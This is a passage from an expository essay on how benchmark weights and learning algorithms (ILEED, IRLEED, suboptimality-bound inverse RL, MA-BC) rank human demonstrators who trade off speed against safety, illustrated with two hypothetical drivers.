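$N$ and $D$ are normally 1 but fall to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road. $P$ is progress, as a share of what a rule-based planner judges safely attainable. $T$ is 1 if the car keeps a minimum time to collision and 0 if it doesn't, and $C$ is 1 if the ride is smooth enough. The weights come from that rule-based planner and from a 2023 nuPlan competition. With these weights, too small a safety margin in one scene out of 100 lowers the score exactly as much as losing one percentage point of progress in all 100 scenes. Researchers still rely on this score. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026) uses it and its successor as main measures.

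How two drivers rank can depend on the weights a score gives to safety and progress. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists the same score, 94.8 out of 100, for the human drivers in the recordings and for DriveZero, a planner that learned without human demonstrations. The humans kept the safety margin in every scene and made 87.5% of the attainable progress. DriveZero kept the margin in 96.0% of scenes and made 93.1% of the progress.

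DriveZero also had a few collisions, each of which reduces or cancels the points from everything else in that scene. Because of these penalties, putting averages into the formula doesn't give a planner's true score, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns. But the published averages still limit what DriveZero would score under other weights to a range narrow enough to determine who would be ahead.

| Weights on progress, safety margin and comfort | Human drivers | DriveZero |
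|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2 (official) | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 93.7 | at least 94.3 |
| 4, 6, 2 | 95.8 | at most 95.3 |

Moving one of the twelve points of weight from the safety margin to progress puts the faster driver ahead, and moving it the other way puts the more cautious one ahead. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that another planner, Qwen-Drive, was trained with the weights 6, 4 and 2.

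*NAVSIM* calls its weights robust because the top three places in its 2024 competition stayed the same when all three weights were equal. Progress and the safety margin already had equal weights, so the check only made comfort more important. Planners fail the comfort criterion in just 0.14% of the cases that Zhu and colleagues examined. The check therefore provides almost no evidence about the trade-off between speed and safety.

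### Trade-offs outside the weights

Thresholds affect the trade-off too. According to *ASSCG* (2026), nuPlan treats any time to collision above 0.95 seconds as safe. A driver who always keeps it at three seconds scores no higher on this criterion than one who keeps it at one second, and may lose points for slower progress. If Cautious is safer than Fast mainly because she exceeds the threshold by more, even a very large weight on time to collision won't help her.

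Leaving out a criterion amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The first NAVSIM score doesn't measure whether a car is driving in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of planned paths that were nearly identical on everything the score measures, but one path in each pair went the wrong way, by 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score was about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on an incomplete score can also make a planner worse on the missing criterion, though it doesn't always. Two versions of a planner called ReCogDrive scored higher after training on the NAVSIM score but drove in the right direction less consistently, while a third planner, NoRD, improved on both.

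NAVSIM's second version does penalise driving in the wrong direction. However, it does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene, an exemption introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025). This is sensible when the human briefly crossed into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. It also makes the demonstrator's driving part of the standard, so this version would be a poor tool for judging demonstrators.

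Benchmarks also differ in how they treat slow driving. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite two scores for the planner Hydra-NeXt on the Bench2Drive benchmark, 65.89 under rules that penalise slow driving and 73.86 under rules that report speed separately and allow more time. They also found that SafeDrive, a notably cautious planner, ranked third of eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute this drop to penalties for slow driving, but the comparison used the rules that leave those penalties out of the main score, so the cause is unclear.

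There is sometimes a good case for dropping a criterion. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that, among twenty planners on Bench2Drive, those with better driving scores tended to drive less comfortably, with a correlation of −0.73. The comfort limits come from ordinary human driving, while the benchmark consists largely of emergencies in which the right response is often to brake hard. The paper therefore leaves comfort out of its main comparison. That is reasonable for emergencies, but the ranking would be less helpful to someone choosing a car for daily commuting.

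A score without fixed weights can still involve a trade-off. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a measure of how often a planner scores above 0.5 on every core criterion at once. Like the delivery firm's limits, this measure can favour a driver who is adequate at everything over one who is excellent at most things and poor at one.

### Operators labelled "better", "okay" and "worse"

Robot datasets usually have simpler scores, but some of them come with ready-made labels of skill. The six operators in the study by Mandlekar and colleagues controlled the arms by smartphone. The resulting dataset, robomimic, calls the experienced pair "better", the adequate pair "okay" and the inexperienced pair "worse". For the task of moving a can between bins, the groups compare as follows:

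| Operators | Mean length of a demonstration | Success after plain behavioural cloning | Success of a network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 143 steps | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| Okay | 181 steps | 72.0% | 95.3% |
| Worse | 304 steps | 56.7% | 92.0% |

The success rates are for robots that learned from each group, not for the operators. On all four tasks that the three groups performed, the less experienced operators took longer, and Mandlekar and colleagues treat the length of a demonstration as a rough measure of its quality.

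The labels in this dataset seem fair, since experience, speed and the success of the trained robot mostly go together. But the task doesn't reward extra speed, because a trained robot succeeds if it gets the can into the bin within 500 steps, whether it takes 150 or 450. Someone who moved slowly to avoid knocking things over would look worse by length, and the success rate wouldn't account for their care. Length would be a misleading guide to quality in a dataset where some operators were slow because they were careful.

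As with the square nut, the value of a pair's recordings depended on the learner and the other data in the set. With plain cloning, adding the "okay" pair's recordings to the "better" pair's raised success from 83.3% to 90.7%, while adding the "worse" pair's instead lowered it to 76.0%.

### Good performers and good teachers

Usefulness as training data thus differs from both how well people perform and how well they could perform. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, measured it directly, using only demonstrations that had succeeded. They trained a robot on all of them and let it attempt the task. They then trained a small classifier to tell the robot's successful attempts from its failures, discarded the demonstrations that looked more like failures, and trained the robot again on the rest.

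In one simulated task, two arms had to fit a peg into a socket. Some of the scripted demonstrations held the parts in a way that could block the overhead camera. The scripts succeeded anyway, but the robot might have trouble copying them because it had only the camera image and its own joint positions. On real robots, the method tended to discard demonstrations that reached for a strawberry from above rather than from the side, or that gripped a pen by the edge of its cap. Both of the discarded techniques worked for the human demonstrators but were unreliable for the robot.

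Removing such demonstrations raised average success on a simulated task with a square nut from 79.9% to 94.4% across six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations. On four tasks with real robots, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, with thirty attempts per task. A skilled performer can evidently be a poor teacher for a particular robot. Chen and colleagues also warn that discarding demonstrations leaves the robot with experience of fewer situations. They recommend the method only for the last stage of training because variety may help earlier, so a recording that is harmful in the last stage can still be useful before it.

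This measure needs no weights, but it requires a definition of success. When a robot had to fill a cup with jelly beans and deliver it, the first version never completed the whole task. Chen and colleagues instead used the share of the task's five steps that the robot completed. That share rose from 27% to 49%, and complete successes rose from none to 20%. The substitute was sensible, but a robot that fetches a cup and never fills it still gets credit.

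For driving, the definition of success would largely decide whose recordings the procedure keeps. If a trip succeeds only when it takes at most 22 minutes, a robot that copies Cautious will nearly always fail, and the procedure will tend to discard her recordings. It will tend to discard Fast's instead if a trip succeeds only when it has no near-misses.

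## What methods that estimate skill from behaviour assume

When a score has fixed weights or a stated definition of success, people can see its assumptions and dispute them. Many algorithms that estimate skill use neither, only recordings labelled with who made them. Fast and Cautious cannot be ranked until somebody weighs minutes against near-misses, so such an algorithm must either leave them unranked or introduce its own trade-off. In three recent methods, the mathematics is simple enough to find the step that introduces the trade-off.

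### Two drivers overtake and one waits

ILEED, the algorithm that Beliaev and colleagues designed for chess archives and robot recordings, assumes that there is one best policy $\pi^*$, which every demonstrator follows more or less closely. Demonstrator $i$ has an expertise parameter $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1. In a situation $s$ with $|A|$ possible actions, the demonstrator follows the best policy with probability $\rho_i$ and otherwise picks an action at random:

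$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i}{|A|}$$

The algorithm must estimate the best policy as well as the expertise values. It uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy and expertise values that together make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

Suppose three drivers each come up behind a slow tractor ten times, and can only overtake or wait. Two of them always overtake and the third always waits. If overtaking is the best action, an expertise of 1 fits the two overtakers perfectly. The third driver fits poorly at any level of expertise, because someone who aims to overtake and makes random mistakes would still overtake at least half of the time. The closest fit is an expertise of 0, which means choosing at random and gives ten waits in a row a probability of 1 in 1,024. If waiting is the best action, two drivers fit this poorly, and the probability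 of all the recordings drops from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,048,576. Maximum likelihood therefore selects overtaking as the best action and gives an expertise of 1 to the two drivers who overtake and 0 to the one who waits.

But she was as consistent as the other two. If two drivers wait and one overtakes, both verdicts reverse, although no driver's skill has changed. If one driver waits and one overtakes, there are two equally good answers, and the algorithm returns one of them by chance.

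The trade-off here roughly follows the majority of recorded decisions rather than the majority of drivers, because the likelihood counts decisions. A car that records one decision per second logs one from a driver who overtakes at once and thirty from a driver who waits behind the tractor for half a minute, so one patient driver can outweigh two impatient ones. Erratic drivers have little influence, since an expertise of 0 already fits them well. If nine drivers choose at random and one always waits, waiting becomes the best policy. The method therefore favours consistency first, and the number of decisions matters when several people are consistent in different ways, as Fast and Cautious are.

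For continuous actions such as steering or speed, ILEED models lower expertise as a wider spread around the best action. It therefore models a driver who steadily keeps to 50 km/h where the best speed is 60 as someone who aims for 60 and often misses.

Expertise can also be hard to tell apart from the policy itself. If everyone overtakes in 80% of cases, that may be the best policy and they may all be experts. Or the best policy may be to always overtake, and everyone may have an expertise of 0.6, since $0.6+0.4/2=0.8$. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique if the skills needed in different situations overlap enough, because a wrong estimate of someone's expertise in one situation would then cause a poor fit in others. The proof assumes that the skills each situation needs are known and that the demonstrators behave as the formula describes. It doesn't cover a driver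 who always waits when the best policy is to overtake, since no value of $\rho_i$ produces her behaviour.

### Results on tasks with an agreed goal

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. Some of these settings were grid-worlds, small simulated mazes in which a trained program acted as the demonstrator and the researchers added random actions. In one maze with obstacles, nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. Behavioural cloning earned a mean reward of 0.18 there and ILEED earned 0.91, but the researchers had generated the mistakes with the same formula that ILEED assumes.

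The human recordings are a harder test. For the square-nut task, they came from operators labelled "better", "okay" and "worse" in robomimic. Across seven combinations of these operators, ILEED succeeded in 66.4% of trials on average, and a network with memory succeeded in 61.6%. Both succeeded in 78.0% when trained on data from all six operators.

The chess test used endgames with only kings and pawns, and divided the players into five groups by rating. The estimated expertise rose slightly with each group, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, although the algorithm was given neither the ratings nor the rules of chess. The policy it learned still played badly. By the chess program Stockfish's evaluation, it lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for a cloned policy and 12.30 for random moves.

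ILEED can also assign one person different levels of expertise in different situations. In a task of three consecutive mazes, each of three simulated demonstrators knew only one maze and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator averaged 0.44, and the policy ILEED learned from all three averaged 0.70. For drivers, this could mean learning from Fast on motorways and from Cautious near schools, which is close to what da Silva wanted from the two parents. But if both drive consistently everywhere, the algorithm still has to go by which manoeuvre has more support in the recordings.

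A good defence of ILEED is that it was meant for tasks like these, where everyone agrees on the goal. Chess ratings come from wins and losses, so they provide an outside check on the expertise estimates, and the estimates passed. Likewise, everyone agrees that dropping the nut is a mistake. The estimates become misleading when someone applies the method to drivers or annotators and still calls the result "expertise", because it may be agreement with the majority.

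Even when demonstrators share a goal, the assumption that their mistakes are random can fail. Pan and colleagues object that real weaknesses usually follow a pattern, as when an otherwise competent person consistently struggles with one skill. They tested ILEED on simulated walking and swimming robots, with data that mixed a fully trained controller with an early, much weaker version of it. When about 90% of the data came from the weak controller, ILEED performed about as well as that controller. For a simulated cheetah, the weak controller scored 4,030, the trained one 15,948, and ILEED 3,768. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the scores in the same order were 1,266, 6,766 and 1,377.

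From the tractor example, we would expect this when most of the data shares the same faults. But shared faults aren't the whole explanation, because ILEED also did badly when half the data was good. Pan and colleagues point to other causes, including that any policy trained only on recordings tends to drift into situations the recordings don't cover.

### Personal rewards around a "true" one

A driver who values safety more than others do isn't making random mistakes, and a later method makes room for her. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that each demonstrator pursues a personal reward, which consists of a "true" reward $r$ shared by everyone and a personal deviation $\varepsilon_i$. In their method, IRLEED, the probability of an action depends on how good it looks under that personal reward:

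$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(\beta_i\,Q_{r+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

$Q_{r+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)$ is roughly the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, measured by their own reward $r+\varepsilon_i$. The precision $\beta_i$ measures how reliably they choose the action that looks best to them. At 0 they act at random, and at very high values they almost always choose that action. ILEED is the special case in which no demonstrator has a personal deviation $\varepsilon_i$, except that it also ignores the later consequences of an action.

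This model can describe Fast and Cautious. Suppose Fast treats one extra near-miss per 100 trips as being as bad as 1 extra minute per trip, while Cautious treats it as being as bad as 3. If the shared rate is 1 minute, Fast sees the task correctly and Cautious exaggerates the danger. But the model can also describe the same two drivers with a different shared rate and different errors.

| Shared price | Fast's deviation | Cautious's deviation | Better driver at the shared price |
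|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +3 | Fast |
| 1 | 0 | +2 | Fast |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | Tie |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | Cautious |

In every row, the shared price and the deviation add up to 1 for Fast and 3 for Cautious. Only these sums enter the formula, so every row gives the recordings exactly the same probability. In general, for any amount $c$,

$$(r+c)+(\varepsilon_i-c)=r+\varepsilon_i,$$

and adding $c$ to the shared reward while subtracting it from everyone's deviation leaves the likelihood unchanged. More recordings of the same people would establish the sums more precisely and do nothing to divide them up.

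Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is one of the solutions, but they note that it isn't the only one and offer no guarantee of finding it. They also observe that the likelihood allows a solution in which the shared reward is zero and each demonstrator has their own reward.

In practice, the ranking depends partly on how the method penalises deviations of personal rewards from the common one. Penalising the squares of these deviations assumes that they are small. Suppose the penalty applied directly to the prices in the table. The shared price with the smallest total penalty would be the average of the personal prices, which is 2 for Fast and Cautious. With two drivers like Fast and one like Cautious, it would be about 1.67, which makes Fast the better driver. With one like Fast and two like Cautious, it would be about 2.33, which makes Cautious better. A penalty on the absolute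 size of the deviations would choose the median instead, so two drivers like Fast would set the price at 1 whatever the third driver's price was. Beliaev and Pedarsani suggest studying which kinds of penalty suit which kinds of data.

The other choice is the order in which the terms are fitted. In the grid-world experiments, the algorithm fitted the shared reward first and began fitting the deviations and precisions only once the shared reward had settled. In the Atari experiments, it did not fit them for the first 300,000 of a million training steps. The shared reward therefore starts as a description of everybody's pooled behaviour, and the deviations and precisions have to account for whatever remains.

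Averaging is a sensible way to remove errors that point in different directions. If five people guess the weight of an ox, their mean is often better than most of the guesses. The researchers built such errors into the grid-world experiments by drawing each simulated demonstrator's deviation at random from a distribution centred on zero. Across 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, IRLEED achieved on average 30.3% more reward than a standard method that treats all the demonstrators as one. But averaging the rates at which Fast and Cautious trade one criterion for another gives a compromise between two people who happened to be in the data. That compromise would be the right rate only if a right rate existed and their errors about it cancelled out.

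The other experiments used tasks with a single score. On the lunar landing game, with three unreliable and biased simulated demonstrators, IRLEED reached 1.34 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.84 for ILEED. For the Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled people. On Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910, compared with 802 for ILEED and 755 for IRLEED without the personal terms. On Q*bert, IRLEED scored 9,336, compared with 5,511 for ILEED and 8,182 for IRLEED without the personal terms.

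The human players in the Space Invaders data outscored the program, averaging 1,801 points against 1,285. But their recordings came from a web browser with different colours and timing, and a policy that IRLEED trained on those recordings alone scored 123. A method like this can easily benefit from giving better players less weight, so its estimates do not necessarily describe anyone's skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked whether the learned reward was correct only in the grid-world, because rewards in complex tasks are hard to interpret.

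### Declaring the skill first

Instead of estimating skill, an engineer can state it in advance and see which rewards are compatible with it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* develops this approach. For each demonstrator $k$, the engineer declares an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on suboptimality, meaning how far the demonstrator falls short of the best attainable return. The method then keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators are within their limits:

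$$\mathcal{R}=\Big\{r:\ \max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\ \text{ for every } k\Big\}$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. This measure requires no theory of how people make mistakes, since a shortfall counts the same whether carelessness or a fixed habit causes it.

The four drivers illustrate what such declarations imply, assuming that nobody can do better than the best of the four. At a price $p$ below 2, Fast has the lowest cost and Cautious falls short by $(26+p)-(20+4p)=6-3p$ minutes. Above 2, Cautious has the lowest cost and Fast falls short by $3p-6$ minutes.

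| Declaration | Prices that remain |
|---|---|
| Fast and Cautious are both perfect | exactly 2 |
| Fast is perfect, Cautious at most 3 minutes short | 1 to 2 |
| Cautious is perfect, Fast at most 3 minutes short | 2 to 3 |
| Both are at most 3 minutes short | 1 to 3 |
| Middling is at most 4 minutes short | 1 to 2.5 |
| Middling is at most 2.5 minutes short | none |

Assuming that both drivers are perfect fixes exactly how many minutes a near-miss counts for, though an engineer may think the assumption modest or even generous. Assuming that only Fast is perfect, and allowing Cautious a shortfall of 3 minutes, rules out every value above 2 minutes. The calculation also works in reverse, from the trade-off to skill. If a near-miss counts for 1.5 minutes, Fast is perfect and Cautious is 1.5 minutes short. If it counts for 3 minutes, Cautious is perfect and Fast is 3 minutes short. The recordings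 alone don't establish either skill or the trade-off, but an assumption about one gives information about the other.

The demonstrations can still show that an engineer has overrated a driver. No price brings Middling within 2.5 minutes of the best driver, so an engineer who assumes she is that close is wrong. A mediocre driver can also help determine the price. If Middling is at most 3 minutes short of the best driver, the price must be exactly 2, the same result as assuming that Fast and Cautious are both perfect.

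Two theorems in the paper generalise this point. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of compatible rewards but never enlarge it. With enough variety among the demonstrators, the set can narrow towards rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to that policy. Both results assume that the declared limits don't exclude the reward the engineer is looking for.

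The limits are often unknown. The paper recommends treating them as settings, starting with loose values and tightening them gradually while monitoring how well the result performs and how badly the constraints conflict. This works if performance can be judged independently, but judging a driver's performance would require knowing the trade-off that the method is supposed to find.

When several rewards remain, the method picks the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy that is known to be worse. Suppose Clumsy is the baseline and the remaining rewards count each near-miss as $p$ minutes, with $p$ between 1 and 3. Fast and Cautious average $23+2.5p$ minutes and Clumsy's total is $27+5p$, so the gap is $4+2.5p$ minutes. It is largest when $p$ is 3, which makes Cautious the better driver. If the engineer measures the same gap in near-misses, it becomes $4/p+2.5$,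 which is largest when $p$ is 1 and makes Fast better. The paper avoids such shifts by requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 over all combinations of state and action. This makes the calculation well defined, but the scale is unrelated to how bad a near-miss is.

The experiments used demonstrators who wanted the same thing but lacked different pieces of knowledge. In one, they crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that teleport whoever enters them. Each demonstrator knew about a single portal and walked past the others. Error was measured by how far the truly best route fell short under the learned reward, so 0 would be perfect. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum-likelihood method with a preset precision for each demonstrator, it only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. With 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal,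 and the likelihood method fits what most of them do.

In the other experiment, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and produced incorrect calls to the rest. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned from their answers to score responses. When comparing a perfect response with one that had at most one wrong tool call, it scored the perfect response higher 64% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75% after learning from all five. The likelihood method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from scoring every response the same.

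These demonstrations show convincingly that a minority can be right and that a method can detect this. However, they involve knowledge that would help everybody, such as the existence of a portal or the correct way to call a multiplication tool. Cautious might still wait even if she learned everything Fast knows about overtaking, because she may trade off the criteria differently.

### Aims and errors in the same behaviour

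All three methods have to assume something beyond what the recordings show. ILEED assumes random mistakes around a shared policy, IRLEED assumes small deviations from a shared reward, and the third method assumes declared limits. A cleverer algorithm would not remove the need for such assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate an agent's preferences from its irrationality.

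"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Cautious could therefore be someone who values safety and drives well, someone who values speed and is bad at achieving it, or someone who wants near-misses and consistently avoids them.

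Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the data, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. One possible explanation pairs the earlier reward, which gives one point for every action the driver would take anyway, with a planner that always takes the action that scores highest at the moment. A program for the driver's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce this pair, so the pair is among the simplest explanations. Under this explanation, every driver chooses perfectly.

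Preferring simpler explanations doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite either. If a planner and a reward explain some behaviour, so do a planner that reverses the reward's sign and the same reward with its sign already reversed. The two explanations are nearly the same length, since they differ by little more than two minus signs.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more recordings would not help. It also allows every conceivable planner, including absurd ones, and requires a programming language in which simple operations have short programs. The last step is a conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence about how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

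Much of this problem is avoidable for the drivers because everyone has agreed that shorter trips and fewer near-misses are better, which rules out the possibility that a driver wants near-misses. This agreement comes from outside the recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and think that people constantly make them about each other, which is how we agree so often about what others want. But the agreement doesn't settle how much extra travel time is worth accepting to avoid a near-miss, and a preference for safety can produce the same slow driving as a lack of skill at high speed. Ranking the two drivers requires a further assumption to distinguish these explanations, and another to decide whose trade-off between time and safety to use.

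### Evidence that separates them

Different combinations of planner and reward can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is even stronger. If Alice were a program, engineers could read the code to see whether it analyses the cards or Bob's manner. They can do this with some artificial demonstrators, provided that the labels in the code are accurate.

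When the demonstrators are people, it is easier to ask them how they weigh the criteria. If Cautious says that she counts a near-miss as 1 minute, her total is 27 minutes and Fast's is 24, so she does 3 minutes worse than Fast by her own standard. Without her answer, an observer would probably have assumed she was slow because she gave near-misses more weight. In IRLEED's terms, honest answers establish each driver's personal weight, but they don't divide it into a shared part and a deviation.

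An instruction to change style, such as the request to drive as if late for a train, gives more direct evidence. It depends on an assumption that the driver is trying to comply, but this is much safer than a guess about her price. (Outcomes can do similar work, as later diagnoses did for Chan and colleagues.)

Existing recordings can also show whether a demonstrator departs from the supposed best policy at random or in a consistent pattern. Suppose ILEED rates a driver at 0, which means that she acts at random, but she has waited behind the tractor ten times out of ten. A driver acting at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this, so an engineer should reject the rating and conclude that she is following some rule, even if it isn't the majority's. An engineer could run this check on every demonstrator with a low score before discarding their recordings.

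A driver who sometimes overtakes and sometimes waits in what seems to be the same situation is more likely to be making errors than one who always does the same thing, though the driver may have noticed a child on the pavement that the recording missed. Consistency shows only that a driver follows a rule, not that the rule reflects a preference. Always braking too late, for example, is a consistent error.

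The last kind of evidence is an answer from somebody trustworthy, and Pan and colleagues show how little of it an algorithm may need. Their method assumes that every demonstrator's data mixes two shared styles, one optimal and one suboptimal, in different proportions. If $d_i(s,a)$ is how often demonstrator $i$'s data contains action $a$ in situation $s$, then

$$d_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,d_{\text{opt}}(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,d_{\text{sub}}(s,a),$$

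where $\alpha_i$ is the demonstrator's expertise. The algorithm trains a classifier to guess who produced each recorded action. Actions that mainly point to some of the demonstrators probably belong to one style, and actions that point to the others belong to the other style. The algorithm uses its current estimates of expertise to sort the actions, uses the sorted actions to improve the estimates, and repeats.

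This separates the two styles without showing which one is good. If we swap the names "optimal" and "suboptimal" and replace every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$, the formula describes the same data. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check the labels of five recorded actions, and if most are wrong, the algorithm swaps every label. They found that checking one action worked about as well as checking five. On the Ant robot, the learned policy scored 5,434 after one check and 6,085 after five when the demonstrators' expertise varied widely, and 5,810 and 5,932 when all the demonstrators were poor.

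With the one remaining ambiguity resolved, the method estimated the expertise of six simulated demonstrators in two tests. When their true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004 on average in each environment. When it ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, the estimates were too high but in the right order. The final policies scored far higher than ILEED's in both tests.

The researchers built the tests with only two styles and told the algorithm what share of the data was good, which real data wouldn't reveal. With the poor demonstrators, where the true share was 10%, setting it to 20% cut the Ant score from 5,932 to 1,757. The procedure also restarts whenever the estimated levels of expertise are nearly equal, so it can't rate everyone as equally skilled.

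In these tests, one controller was better by an agreed score, and the algorithm still needed an expert to identify it. Suppose the data contains a fast style and a cautious style, and that Fast uses the fast style 90% of the time and Cautious uses it 10% of the time. The algorithm could separate the styles and estimate both percentages accurately. If the engineer then shows one overtaking manoeuvre to someone from a courier firm, who calls it good driving, Fast gets an expertise of 0.9 and Cautious gets 0.1. If someone from a school calls the same manoeuvre bad driving, the scores are swapped, so the engineer chooses the trade-off by choosing whom to ask.

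## Learning from demonstrators without ranking them

An engineer can train a machine on recordings from both Fast and Cautious without deciding who drives better. If they differ only in their priorities, the machine can learn several ways of driving, and its user can choose among them. Training a single policy on everyone's recordings doesn't give the user that choice and can produce driving that suits nobody.

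### Why merging recordings can fail

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that cloning a merged dataset can yield a policy that is worse on every criterion than another available policy. This can happen even if every expert is on the Pareto front and the data is unlimited. Their proof uses a task with one situation, two criteria and three actions. If we call the criteria speed and safety, each action earns these points every time someone takes it:

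| Action | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| The speed expert's | 1 | 0 |
| The safety expert's | 0 | 1 |
| One that neither expert takes | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Both experts are on the front, because no other policy earns full marks on the criterion they put first. A policy cloned from equal amounts of their data takes each expert's action half of the time, so it averages 1/2 on both criteria. The third action would earn 5/6 on both. Over a whole run with discount factor $\gamma$, the merged policy falls short on each criterion by

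$$\frac{5/6-1/2}{1-\gamma}=\frac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it earns 50 points on each criterion when 83 were possible. More recordings would only confirm the even split.

The third action could have any value between 1/2 and 1, so the theorem shows that merging can fail but gives little indication of how badly it usually fails. The same could happen with the drivers. If a policy with 22 minutes and 2 near-misses is attainable, it dominates a rota of Fast and Cautious, which averages 23 minutes and 2.5 near-misses.

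A merged policy can also do worse than a rota because it may switch styles within a trip. A car that pulls out to overtake like Fast and then drops back like Cautious takes the risk of overtaking but saves no time. One of the team's test environments is a maze with gold down one branch and a gem down the other. Every step in the corridor leading to the fork carries a 10% risk of ending the run with nothing. Each expert heads straight for one prize, but the merged policy switches between the two and spends more steps in the corridor.

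Merging is harmless if both experts are optimal under the same trade-off. The team also proves that a policy that takes either expert's action in each situation is then optimal under that trade-off. Fast and Cautious both have a total of 28 when each near-miss counts as 2 minutes, so merging their recordings would be safe if no policy could score below 28 at that weighting. The policy with 22 minutes and 2 near-misses would score 26, and merging would no longer be safe. The recordings alone don't show whether such a policy exists.

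### Sharing only what nobody disputes

Training a separate policy on each expert's recordings avoids the problem but wastes data. Fast and Cautious presumably both stop at red lights, and each could help the other's policy learn to do so. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm, Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning or MA-BC, shares data in three steps:

1. Find the situations in which two experts acted differently.
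2. Remove those situations from the merged data and treat the rest as shared.
3. Train one policy per expert on the shared data and all of that expert's own recordings.

Behind the slow tractor, where some drivers overtake and others wait, each policy therefore follows its own driver, and nobody has to be wrong.

The team also proves how much data this takes. Suppose the experts all act alike in $S$ situations and differ in $K$. Expert $\ell$ supplies $N_\ell$ recorded decisions, and all the experts together supply $N$. On average, no available policy beats the one learned from expert $\ell$ on every criterion by more than

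$$\varepsilon_\ell=\frac{1}{e(1-\gamma)^2}\left(C_\ell\,\frac{S}{N}+\frac{K}{N_\ell}\right),$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Everybody's data reduces the first term, and only the expert's own data reduces the second. The factor $C_\ell$ measures how well the merged data covers the shared situations that expert $\ell$ encounters. It is 1 if all the experts encounter them equally often. If the others never reach some of them, it rises to $N/N_\ell$, and the guarantee is no better than for separate training.

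Suppose there are 1,000 situations, the experts differ in 50, and $C_\ell$ is 1. If two experts supply equal amounts of data, each must provide about 53% as many recordings as separate training would require for the same guarantee. With ten experts who differ only in those 50 situations, each must provide about 15%. The team proves that no method that uses only recordings and returns a policy for each expert can improve the guarantee across all tasks by more than a constant factor.

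In three simulated environments, with 100 trials each, the merged policy never reached the Pareto front, however much data it had. Separate policies and MA-BC both did, and MA-BC needed less data. But MA-BC treats the experts as agreeing wherever the recordings show no disagreement, which is risky when there are few recordings. In one environment, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or spend longer reaching a more valuable one. With five recordings from each expert, MA-BC's time-saving policy borrowed moves from the treasure-seeking expert that led it away from the nearest treasure in four places. With fifty recordings from each, the data showed the experts disagreeing in three of those places, and the policy was correct there.

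The idea is harder to apply to steering and speed, because two drivers almost never reach exactly the same state. The team instead shared data between states within a chosen distance of each other, and tested this on a simulated drone with a fast expert and an energy-saving one. A large distance helped when data was scarce but hurt when there was more. This version has no guarantee, and the test used the experts' true controllers, which a real engineer wouldn't have, to calculate how similar their actions had to be.

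MA-BC can sometimes work without labels showing who made each recording. If one recording shows a driver waiting behind the tractor and braking at an amber light, both actions belong to the same person, and enough such links can sort the disputed actions by driver. With three or more drivers, however, the method requires that no two of them act alike in any disputed situation. For example, two drivers waiting while a third overtakes would violate this requirement.

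### Policies between two experts

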